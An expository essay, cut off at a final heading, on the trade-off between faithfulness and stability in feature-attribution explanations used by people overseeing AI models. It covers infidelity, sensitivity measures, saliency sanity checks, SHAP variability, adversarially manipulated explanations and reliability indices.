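# Faithfulness and stability in explanations used to oversee AI

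## What faithful and stable explanations are

An explanation of an AI model's output describes what the output depends on, that is, how the output would change if some part of the input or of the model's internal state changed. People who oversee AI models use explanations to judge whether to trust an output, to find faults and to decide when to step in. They usually want these explanations to be faithful and stable. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the output depends on. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Explanations of very simple models can have both properties without a trade-off, but this is often not true of neural networks, because a network's output can depend on details of one input that have no influence on its output for an almost identical input.

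In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) considered an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, that relies on both the object in the picture and background noise. The object matters for every picture, but the noise matters only for some. They asked, "Should the explanation include the noisy pixels?" They thought there was probably no absolute answer, and gave one for each of two purposes. Someone debugging the classifier wants to trace the output back to everything in the input that produced it, so the explanation should include the noisy pixels. Someone who wants to understand the classifier, and the part of the world it models, needs the aspects that the classifier uses consistently across similar inputs, so the explanation should leave the noise out. They added that an explanation meant for understanding may even have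 to vary less than the model does.

There are three views about which dependencies an explanation should report. The first is that it should report all of them, whatever the purpose, because leaving one out misdescribes the model. The second is that it should report only those that survive small changes to the input, because a reader learns nothing from the rest about the next, slightly different case. The third is that the overseer's task should decide, which is what Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's two answers amount to.

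### What an explanation adds to the output

An overseer is a person whose job is to limit the risks of using an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a loop of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, and intervening. One of its examples is a tool that reads CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist can override a single reading, and a developer who watches many readings over weeks can retrain the tool.

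Such a tool's basic output is a number, such as a 0.9 probability of bleeding. The radiologist cannot tell from this number whether it is based on the blood or on a mark that one make of scanner leaves in the corner of its images. Gaube and colleagues list explanations, system logs, uncertainty estimates and alerts as further cues that can help. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes how inaccurate explanations can mislead people. A clinician who uses one to check that a diagnosis is based on medically relevant evidence may end up relying on the model for the wrong reasons, and a developer who uses one to find the irrelevant feature behind an error may fix the wrong thing. Even an accurate explanation does not guarantee good oversight, and Gaube and colleagues list the limited effectiveness of explainability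 among the known obstacles.

### Attributions and the gradient

Much of the mathematics in this field concerns one kind of explanation, the attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. A feature might be a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. For a model with *d* features, an attribution is a list of *d* numbers, usually written φ.

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes by a very small amount. If brightening a pixel by 0.001 raises the classifier's score by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is about 2.

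For a linear model, the gradient is a perfectly faithful and perfectly stable explanation. For example, the loan-scoring model f(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, each in suitable units, has the gradient (2, −3). This explanation is faithful because it predicts the effect of any change in income or debt, large or small, and stable because it is the same for every applicant. The question about noisy pixels cannot arise here, because the model depends on its inputs in the same way everywhere.

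A neural network's gradient differs from input to input, and so do most other attributions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrated this with two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. On artificial data with two features, both methods gave steady attributions for a linear classifier. For a two-layer neural network trained on the same task, the attributions varied considerably between some neighbouring points. Their measurements on real data were consistent with this.

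The gradient can also mislead without varying. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, close to the limit of 1. By x = 1, however, the curve has flattened, which is called saturation, and the gradient is only 0.034. Anyone who reads the gradient as a measure of importance will conclude that the feature hardly matters. The gradient accurately describes the effect of tiny changes to the feature but greatly understates the effect of removing it, so a measure of faithfulness has to specify which changes it covers.

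### Infidelity

Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Faithfulness is judged against the model, not against the facts or a reader's sense of what is reasonable. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful explanation highlights the grass. An explanation that highlighted the cow would be unfaithful, even if it seemed more reasonable.

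Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned the idea into a number. An attribution implies predictions about how the output will move when the input changes, so an evaluator can make the changes and check the predictions. Infidelity is the average squared error:

infidelity = E[(I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

Here x is the input and f(x) is the model's output, as a single number such as the score for one category. I is a change to the input, with one entry per feature, which the evaluator draws at random from a distribution they choose. The changed input is x − I, so f(x) − f(x − I) is how much the output actually falls. The term I·φ is the fall that the attribution predicts, calculated by multiplying each feature's change by its attribution and adding up the results. E is the average over the random draws. Lower infidelity means a more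 faithful attribution, and zero means that the predicted fall matches the actual fall for every draw.

In the loan model, for example, suppose the evaluator reduces either income or debt by one unit, with equal chances. The attribution (2, −3) predicts both effects exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The attribution (2, 0), which leaves out debt, still predicts the effect of changing income but is off by 3 for debt, so its infidelity is (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. If the evaluator changed only income, this second attribution would also have an infidelity of 0.

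What infidelity measures therefore depends heavily on the choice of I. It can replace the whole input with a blank baseline, delete some of the features, cover a square patch of an image or add noise. Yeh and colleagues proved that when I changes a single feature, the attribution with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient as the change shrinks towards zero. Other choices of I lead to other well-known attributions, including the Shapley values behind SHAP. In the saturation example, with I = 1, the gradient has an infidelity of about 0.92, while an attribution of 0.993 has none.

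*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated family of changes and a stated tolerance, and requires the model's training to have covered the altered states that those changes produce. The training requirement addresses a known problem, which is that deleting features can create inputs unlike any real one. The output may then fall because the input is strange, whether or not the deleted features were important. There are several other measures of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues show that two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

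### Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz ratio

To measure stability, one compares the attribution at an input with the attributions at inputs close by. Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a given distance *r* of the input:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

The bars denote the size of a difference, φ(x) is the attribution at x, and y runs over the neighbours of x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had earlier used the local Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the explanation by the distance that produced it:

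Lipschitz ratio = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over the same neighbours

If the attribution is (2, −3) at one input and (2, 1) at another input 0.1 away, the explanation changes by 4, and the ratio for that pair is 4/0.1 = 40.

The two measures behave differently where an explanation jumps. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which make the model's output a set of flat pieces joined at creases. The gradient is constant on each piece and changes abruptly at a crease. Two inputs on either side of a crease can be arbitrarily close together, so the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit, while max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do. Both are worst-case measures, so a single crease can determine their values. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of such measures, describes an alternative that averages the change over the neighbourhood.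 No particular value of the Lipschitz ratio counts as good in itself, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods.

In both formulas, f appears only through φ. As Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that gave the same numbers for every input would get the best possible score, zero, on both and would explain nothing. Stability is therefore worth having only if the explanation is also faithful to some degree.

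### Retrained models, rival methods and repeated runs

Stability can also mean that an explanation stays the same when the model is retrained, as in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026). The paper's example is a credit model with two closely correlated features, annual income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model is trained twenty times, changing only the random seed, SHAP can rank income as the main driver about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The paper proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, unchanged by retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. This is because equally good models put the two features in opposite orders, and one fixed ranking cannot match both.

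Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, and compared pairs of similarly accurate networks on inputs where both gave the same answer. The features with the highest attributions often differed between the two networks. On tabular data, these features generally overlapped least when the networks started from different random weights. The researchers caution that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms inside the networks.

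These results concern retrained models and are not evidence about how explanations vary between similar inputs to one model. The impossibility proof places no limit on how stable an explanation can be across such inputs. If a retrained model relies on different features, a faithful explanation should change. Subhash and colleagues describe a test that requires a change, in which researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones and an attribution fails if it stays the same.

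Agreement between methods is a separate matter, because it concerns explanations of the same model on the same input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes the question of which method to trust for a given model from the question of whether explanations hold across equivalent models. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. By disagreement, the interviewees mostly meant different top features, a different order among them or opposite signs. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so one of the study's measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the saturation example, one method may give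 0.034 and another 0.993, and each is correct for a different size of change.

Explanations can differ even when the method, model and input stay the same. SHAP's usual estimators rely on random sampling, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs can return different attributions. This variation comes from the estimator and carries no information about the model.

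### Why the two goals pull apart

Stability across nearby inputs conflicts with faithfulness when the model's own dependencies change quickly. For example, the one-feature model f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is a straight line with a fine ripple. Its output is always within 0.01 of the line, so small changes to the input have small effects, which is usually called robustness. But its gradient, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), is 11 at x = 0 and about −9 at x = 0.0031. Like the noisy pixels, the ripple is a real dependency that reverses after a very small change in the input.

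An explanation that is faithful about very small changes has to show a strong positive influence at the first of those inputs and a strong negative one at the second. If it gives both inputs the same number, the best choice is 1, which is off by 10 each time. More generally, if the gradients at two neighbouring inputs differ by D and the attributions differ by only s, then at least one attribution is off by (D − s)/2 or more. Subhash and colleagues note that a faithful explanation of a quickly changing function may itself need to change quickly.

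Many explanations change much more around an input than the model's behaviour does. Yeh and colleagues showed that such an explanation must have large infidelity somewhere nearby. This kind of instability is a failure of faithfulness, and reducing it can improve both faithfulness and stability. Smoothing, which averages an explanation over nearby inputs, does this under certain conditions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that faithfulness and stability are "not strictly opposed", and that the real tension is between faithfulness at the exact input and faithfulness averaged over nearby inputs.

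The rippled line confirms them. A step of 0.0001 from x = 0 moves the output by 0.0011, which is what an attribution of 11 predicts and eleven times what an attribution of 1 predicts. A step of 1 moves the output by about 1.01, so the attribution of 1 is nearly exact and 11 is far too large. For most purposes, an overseer who sees only the attribution of 1 loses very little. But if the model's output is within 0.01 of a cut-off for approving a loan, the ripple, which the stable explanation leaves out, can determine whether the loan is approved.

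## The case for reporting every dependency

A fragile dependency, like the one in the loan decision, vanishes or reverses when the input changes slightly. It still helped produce the output, so anyone who has to answer for the output may need to know about it.

### Repairing a model

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes debugging as finding the internal origins of a problematic output and correcting them, either by modifying the model directly or by retraining it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola included the noisy pixels in explanations meant for this kind of debugging.

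The argument is strongest when the developer does not yet know which dependency is at fault. Suppose the CT tool reports bleeding in a healthy head because of a few bright specks, and would not have done so if the specks had been one pixel further left. An explanation that leaves out fragile dependencies will attribute the output to something else, such as an unusually shaped ventricle. The developer then collects more training scans with unusual ventricles, which does not fix the error. Because the developer cannot recover a cause that the explanation left out, it is safer to report every dependency and let the developer set aside the irrelevant ones later.

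The 2026 paper also raises a difficulty for this argument. It says a testable debugging claim needs "a stable causal unit", predictable effects when someone intervenes on that unit, and clear criteria for success. Many current accounts of what happens inside models don't meet these requirements, because the supposed component turns out to behave like one correlated direction among many. A fragile dependency doesn't seem to meet them either. The developer can still test it on the scan in question by erasing the specks and checking that the output changes, but that test gives little indication of how a repair will affect other scans. An exact trace can therefore find the cause of one bad output, but a repair that works more widely also requires knowing what the model does consistently.

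### Instability as a finding about the model

In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) classify the ways explanations go wrong. They call explanations unstable when similar cases with similar outcomes get conflicting explanations. This may happen because the explanation method relies on random sampling, because the user sees two cases as similar when the model does not, or because the model's own behaviour changes abruptly between cases. Such abrupt changes can occur because the task is complex, the model is complex or the model is not robust. When the model's behaviour changes abruptly, a faithful explanation has to change too, so its instability is correct. Bove and colleagues conclude that instability can be a failure or a desired characteristic, and that more local explanations tend to be less stable.

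If a loan model's score rises with income for one applicant and falls with income for another who is nearly identical, the model is erratic for applicants like these. An overseer who knows this may send similar applications to a human. A stable explanation would make the model look steadier than it is. Bove and colleagues cite several proposals to measure instability and show it to users as a kind of uncertainty, but warn that users may take instability as proof of unfairness and reject the whole system.

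This argument assumes that a change in the explanation comes from the model rather than the explanation method, which is sometimes hard to tell. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. The classifier's probability for the right breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient-based explanation looked very different. The gradient is an exact calculation, so the model's response to tiny changes did differ between the two images, but in details that made almost no difference to the output. On handwritten digits, LIME's explanations also changed a lot while the probabilities barely moved. LIME works from random samples, so some of that change may have come from LIME itself.

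Infidelity can help separate these cases. If it is low at both inputs for changes of the size that matters to the overseer, the two explanations differ because the model's behaviour differs. If it is high at either input, the explanation there is inaccurate, so its instability is not evidence about the model. Bove and colleagues recommend assessing faithfulness before any other property, partly because developers can do it without involving users.

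### Stable explanations that ignore the model

Stability cannot be the only aim, because an explanation that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but explains nothing. Yeh and colleagues add that when a model is sensitive to its input, reducing an explanation's sensitivity may make it more like this constant explanation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular explanation methods seemed to depend very little on the model. A saliency map shows an attribution for an image as a picture in which the influential pixels stand out. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and checked at each step whether the maps changed.

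Maps made from the plain gradient changed when the network was randomized, as did those from GradCAM, a method based on the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through the ReLUs, did not change however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input both multiply gradients by the input, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the attributions lost all correlation with the originals almost at once.

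In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which picks out sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail these tests cannot help with debugging.

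### What later work made of the randomization test

Later researchers agreed that an explanation should depend on the model it explains, but found serious problems with the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that its results depend on the task. In a standard digit image, the digit is the only object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps can be correct for both. They designed tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. It therefore passed the test, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak a basis for choosing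 between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the test with a more direct check of faithfulness, in which they blurred parts of an image and measured whether the output changed as the map implied. Guided Backprop clearly outperformed the plain gradient on this check, reversing the order that the randomization test gives. They found two reasons for the conflict:

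- The test rewards noise. It gives its best scores to maps that have no correlation before and after randomization, and a method that returned random dots would achieve this.
- Randomizing from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, whether its weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both times, and the test counts that similarity against it.

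Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. On one network, this narrowed the largest gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. Another randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the maps become, but no method was consistently best on this measure.

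*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, treats sensitivity to the model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. That still seems right if the test randomizes the weights of the whole network and a random network should get a different map on the task. Otherwise, even failing the test is only weak evidence that an explanation is incorrect.

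The test is also weaker evidence about stability than it may appear, because it changes the model and leaves the input alone. In Yeh and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet photographs, Guided Backprop, which failed the randomization test, was hardly more stable than the gradient, which passed (max-sensitivity of 1.09 against 1.16). The test also doesn't show that an explanation must include fragile dependencies, because an explanation that reported only the persistent ones would also change if the weights became random.

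### Faults that affect few inputs

Many of the faults that worry overseers affect only a small share of inputs. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) gives two reasons to want to understand a model even after extensive testing. One is the adversarial example, an input altered in a way that people may not notice but that drastically changes the output. The other is the Clever Hans prediction, a correct answer reached through an irrelevant cue. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) proposed using explanations to debug models with this fault.

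The argument is that filtering explanations for stability discards the dependencies behind some faults. This is largely true of adversarial examples, which exploit a model's steep response to tiny changes in its input. An explanation that omits fragile dependencies is likely to omit the one an attacker would use, and averaging over nearby inputs can completely hide a narrow spike in the output.

The argument works only for fragile faults, and reliance on an irrelevant cue is often not fragile. The scanner mark, for example, may be rare across a hospital's whole collection because it appears only on scans from one make of scanner. But a slight change to one of those scans leaves the mark in place, and the tool still relies on it. An explanation limited to dependencies that survive small changes would therefore still report the mark. It would omit the mark only if it were limited to dependencies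 shared by scans of every make.

### The model as its own explanation

The main objection is that nobody could read an explanation that reported everything. The most faithful explanation of a neural network is a complete description of the network, and as Schuster and Boge point out, that is too complex for people to understand. Any explanation a person can grasp leaves something out. Schuster and Boge adopt Søgaard's account of this trade-off between abstraction and faithfulness, which treats explaining a model as a weighted minimization. In symbols, the task is to choose the explanation g of a model f that minimizes

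discrepancy(g, f) + λ · size(g)

The discrepancy is how far the explanation's predictions are from the model's outputs, and the size is, for example, how many numbers it contains. The weight λ sets how much accuracy one will give up to make the explanation one number smaller. With λ at zero, nothing prevents the explanation from being as large as the model. As λ grows, the best explanation gets smaller and less accurate. Schuster and Boge think the right balance depends on the context, with more detail for debugging and more abstraction for a user deciding whether to trust a prediction.

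The rippled line f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is an example. Describing it with only the slope of 1 takes one number and leaves an average squared error of 0.00005. Adding the ripple's height and frequency brings the total to three numbers and removes the error. If each number adds a penalty of λ, the shorter explanation has the lower total when 0.00005 + λ is less than 3λ, which happens when λ is above 0.000025. The explanation then omits the ripple because it is small, and the calculation does not take the ripple's fragility into account.

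The size of a faithful explanation also depends on the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers trained language models in which most weights are zero, then looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. For a model of a given size, more sparsity made the circuits simpler but reduced capability.

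### Shortening without filtering

Defenders of full reporting can accept that explanations must be short and still reject any preference for persistent dependencies. On their view, an explanation should list as many dependencies as fit, starting with those that contributed most to the output, whether or not they are fragile.

Shortness and stability are separate properties. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME was the method most affected by small changes to digit images, and they attributed this to its sparse explanations, which assign influence to a few patches of the image. Part of the reason may be that a cut-off creates instability. If two features have influences of 0.31 and 0.30 and the explanation lists only one, a slight change in the input can swap them. The explanation then looks completely different although the model's behaviour has hardly changed, so readers can't assume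 that every change in a short list reveals something about the model.

A more serious problem is that "contributed most" needs a measure, and the measure can bring the preference back. Suppose a model has two dependencies, each of which moves the output by 1 when active. One is active for every input and the other for one input in a hundred. If the discrepancy is the average squared error over all inputs, leaving out the first gives an error of 1 and leaving out the second gives an error of 0.01. Minimizing the discrepancy will therefore drop the second long before the first, although both change the output by the same amount when active. The same happens to a fragile dependency when the average covers a neighbourhood of the input and the dependency holds in only a small part of it.

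There are two ways to avoid this. One is to measure the discrepancy for a stated change to the single input in question, so that both dependencies count fully whenever both are active. Yeh and colleagues did something similar with pictures of birds and frogs that had captions beside them. They trained one classifier that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption, then computed the attribution with the lowest infidelity for removing one half of the image. People shown this attribution correctly identified the classifier's cue 88% of the time, compared with 47% for the plain gradient. However, removing half the image exactly matched the question of which half the classifier used, and a developer who did not already suspect the caption might not have thought to test that change.

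The other way is to use the largest error instead of the average. Leaving out either dependency then gives an error of 1, however rare the dependency is. But the explanation must include every dependency that has a large effect anywhere in the range it covers, so it stays short only if the model has few of them. A short explanation can therefore treat fragile and persistent dependencies alike when it covers a single output and a known type of change. A short summary of a complicated model's behaviour over many inputs usually cannot, because it has room for only some dependencies, and selecting them by average error favours those that hold most often.

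## The case for reporting only stable dependencies

Choosing a summary by its average error favours persistent dependencies as a side effect. Some researchers think explanations should favour them on purpose, because people rarely use an explanation only for the exact input it describes. A radiologist who learns why the CT tool flagged one scan will apply that knowledge to the next one.

### Using an explanation on the next case

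Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave two reasons for wanting stability. An explanation that holds for the area around an input, not just the input itself, should change little within that area. And people who want a simple substitute for the model so they can predict what it will do with similar inputs need an explanation that still works for those inputs.

A short calculation shows how much stability this takes. Suppose the attribution at a neighbouring input y predicts the effect of a change I with an error of at most e. An overseer who uses the attribution from x instead will be off by at most

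e + ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ · ‖I‖

The second term is the distance between the two attributions multiplied by the size of the change. Suppose a loan model has the exact attribution (2, −3) for one applicant and (2, 1) for a nearly identical applicant. An overseer who applies the first attribution to the second applicant will expect one more unit of debt to lower the score by 3. The extra debt raises the score by 1 instead, so the prediction is off by 4. If the second attribution were (2, −2.9), the error would be 0.1.

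Forcing an explanation to be stable reduces the second term but can increase e. On the rippled line, the exact gradient of 11 at x = 0 predicts the effect of a tiny step from there far better than the stable attribution of 1 does. However, the stable attribution is more accurate at the neighbouring input x = 0.0031, where a step of 0.0001 lowers the output by 0.0009. A prediction using 11 is off by 0.002 there, and one using 1 is off by 0.001.

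### The 2018 measurements

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven attribution methods for stability. Three of them, LIME, SHAP and occlusion (which covers parts of the input), change the input and measure the effect on the output. The other four were the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time.

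For each test input, the researchers searched a small surrounding region for the neighbour with the largest Lipschitz ratio. They used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones, with 200 trials per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The search can miss the worst neighbour, so its results are lower bounds on the true ratios, and the bounds are probably looser for LIME and SHAP.

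They ran the tests on several kinds of data:

- On standard tabular datasets, they used LIME and SHAP to explain random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees.
- COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, consists of categories, so a tiny change to a feature makes little sense. Here they compared about 600 real test cases with one another.
- On handwritten digits, they explained a convolutional network with all seven methods. Small changes significantly affected every method, and even random noise was enough to change the LIME and occlusion maps dramatically.
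- On ImageNet photographs, they explained a ResNet, a deep image classifier. The search was so slow that they ran it on only a few images.

The two near-identical photographs of a bull mastiff with very different saliency maps came from the ImageNet search. The altered photograph was the worst neighbour the search found, so it shows that such changes are possible but not how common they are. Overall, the methods that change the input were less stable than those that use gradients.

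The ratio does not account for how much the model's output changes between the two inputs. A random forest's output changes in steps, so it may have differed substantially between some of the close pairs in the tabular tests. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, describe a similar criticism by Agarwal and colleagues, who objected that the measure assumes a model behaves similarly on nearby inputs. Agarwal and colleagues proposed further measures that compare the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representation.

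### Manipulated explanations

An attacker can also exploit an explanation that shifts under imperceptible changes to the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who uses a saliency map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. An attacker who altered the image imperceptibly might draw the doctor's attention away from the relevant tissue. The change would be hard to detect because the predicted label would stay the same.

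Ghorbani and colleagues showed that such alterations exist. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for small changes that would keep the label but alter the explanation as much as possible. They succeeded with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. In one photograph, they moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate. They traced the weakness to the way a network's output curves in a space with many dimensions.

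Random changes to the pixels also altered the maps, which on average kept less than 30% of their 1,000 most influential pixels. The maps would look more stable to a viewer than this low overlap implies, because Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random changes left their overall shape largely intact. The deliberate changes moved the maps' focus much further.

If an explanation is proven to change only slightly within some distance of the input, no alteration within that distance can redirect it. Sarpong and Commey list attributions with such a guarantee as an open research direction. In the meantime, researchers search for damaging changes and report the worst they find. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses such a search because random samples cannot cover every direction in which an image can change. On ImageNet, its variant of integrated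 gradients was on average about 90 times more stable than the next-best method. This is strong evidence of stability against that search, though a different search might find larger changes.

### Two accounts of near-identical cases

Suppose the CT tool gives the same reading for two scans that look alike, but one explanation points to the left side of the head and the other to the right. The radiologist has reason to doubt both explanations, since nothing she can see justifies the difference. Her doubt is sound if the model treats the scans alike, but if it doesn't, both explanations may be correct.

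When the input is the same, the second possibility is ruled out. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives the example of Alice, whose loan application is rejected by a model. SHAP first attributes the decision mainly to her savings, employment history and the length of the loan. When rerun on the same model and data, it instead names her checking account, existing credit lines and credit history. Alice can't tell which of these to improve or contest, and she has no basis in the model for preferring either list.

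An overseer can check for this problem by repeating the explanation before comparing cases. Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times per input and counted how many of the top-ranked features had a reliably distinct position. SHAP's explanations were practically identical across runs on two of their four datasets. They used a single background dataset, the sample from which SHAP fills in missing features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* varied this sample between runs, which may be why it found much more disagreement.

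In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues asked 30 people to predict students' performance with the help of explanations that changed either a little or a lot when a student's details changed slightly. Participants reported similar trust in both kinds. The researchers also measured trust by the share of appropriate decisions participants made, which was higher with the stable explanations. However, the large fluctuations were simulated, so they gave no information about the model. The study is therefore evidence against spurious instability, but not against explanations that change because the model's behaviour does.

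*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) reports another experiment, in which people watched a model learn over several rounds. Without explanations, 35% believed the model had learned the correct rule. Only 12% believed this when they saw explanations that did not stabilize. These explanations varied as the model learned, not between similar inputs. The researchers considered the drop in trust appropriate, and removing the variation would have taken away a useful warning.

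### An index of reliability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, treat stability as one part of a broader property, reliability. They propose four axioms for a reliable explanation:

- Small changes to the input, such as sensor noise, should change the explanation only slightly.
- If two features carry the same information, such as a height in inches and in centimetres, merging them should not alter the explanation.
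- Small changes to the model during training or an update should have only small effects on the explanation.
- A slight shift in the population of inputs should change the average explanation only slightly.

Only the input axiom concerns stability between similar inputs. To measure how well a method satisfies each axiom, the researchers apply many changes of the relevant kind and average the distance between the explanations before and after. They call this average the drift, Δ, and convert it into an index:

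reliability = 1 / (1 + Δ)

The index is 1 for an explanation that never changes and 0.5 for one with a drift of 1. Because it averages over ordinary variation, the index is more relevant to an overseer worried about noisy sensors than to one worried about attackers.

On recordings of brain activity, integrated gradients, SHAP and DeepLIFT had drifts between 0.94 and 1.00 under input noise, which gives an index of about 0.5. Random attributions had a drift of about 7, or an index of 0.12. On small photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.99. Sengupta and colleagues warn that drift in images is not directly comparable with drift in other data, so no single value of the index is enough to call an explanation reliable.

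Their comparison between methods should also be read with caution. MCIR was the only method with no drift in any test, but the researchers developed it themselves, and it has zero drift by construction. The results also include a negative drift for SHAP across model updates, which is impossible because drift is an average distance.

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be reliable to be useful, but that reliability isn't sufficient. A constant explanation, for example, gets a perfect reliability score and is useless. But one of their results counts against the claim that reliability is necessary. They compared four explanations by how well a simple model could predict the outcome from the features each ranked highest. Gradient-times-input was the most useful, accounting for 87% of the variation, yet it had the lowest reliability from one time step to the next, at 0.21.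 An explanation can evidently vary a lot and still identify the right features.

### Similar cases and distinct cases

Schuster and Boge also require explanations to differ when cases do, which avoids rewarding constant explanations. They define a case z as an input and the model's output for it, and write X(z) for a method's explanation of that case. Their account has three criteria, with tolerances that depend on the context.

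The similarity criterion says that a method should explain similar cases similarly:

if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

Here d′ measures the distance between cases and d the distance between explanations. The distinctness criterion says that a method should explain distinct cases differently:

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

The agreement criterion applies once several methods have met both of these. Methods with the same explanatory goal should give matching explanations of the same case, translated into a common form if necessary, and different explanations of distinct cases. The reasoning is that methods with different sources of error are unlikely to agree by accident. This works less well for methods that share sources of error, such as LIME and SHAP, which both depend on samples of altered inputs.

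The distinctness criterion partly accommodates people who want every dependency reported. Schuster and Boge point out that a method meeting only the similarity criterion might give the same explanation for two inputs that look alike but get clearly different outputs, which would conceal the model's vulnerability to adversarial examples. A method meeting only the distinctness criterion could instead exaggerate the model's sensitivity to minor changes.

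When moving a few bright specks by one pixel changes the CT tool's output, the two nearly identical scans are distinct cases and need different explanations. The two photographs of the bull mastiff are also nearly identical, but so are their outputs, so the similarity criterion requires similar maps. Together, the criteria allow explanations to include a fragile dependency only when it noticeably changes the output.

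That is a reasonable compromise, but the distinctness criterion doesn't guarantee correct explanations. It requires only that the explanations of the two scans differ, so two different explanations would satisfy it even if both were wrong and neither mentioned the specks. It can also reject a correct explanation, such as the gradient of the linear loan model, which is the same for rich and poor applicants. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions where distinct cases may credibly share an explanation, but for this model the exception would have to cover every pair of applicants.

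Schuster and Boge acknowledge that a consistent explanation can still be wrong. They argue that an explanation that fails the criteria is unreliable, and they leave it to future experiments to determine how often explanations that meet the criteria are right.

### Whether a fragile model deserves a fragile explanation

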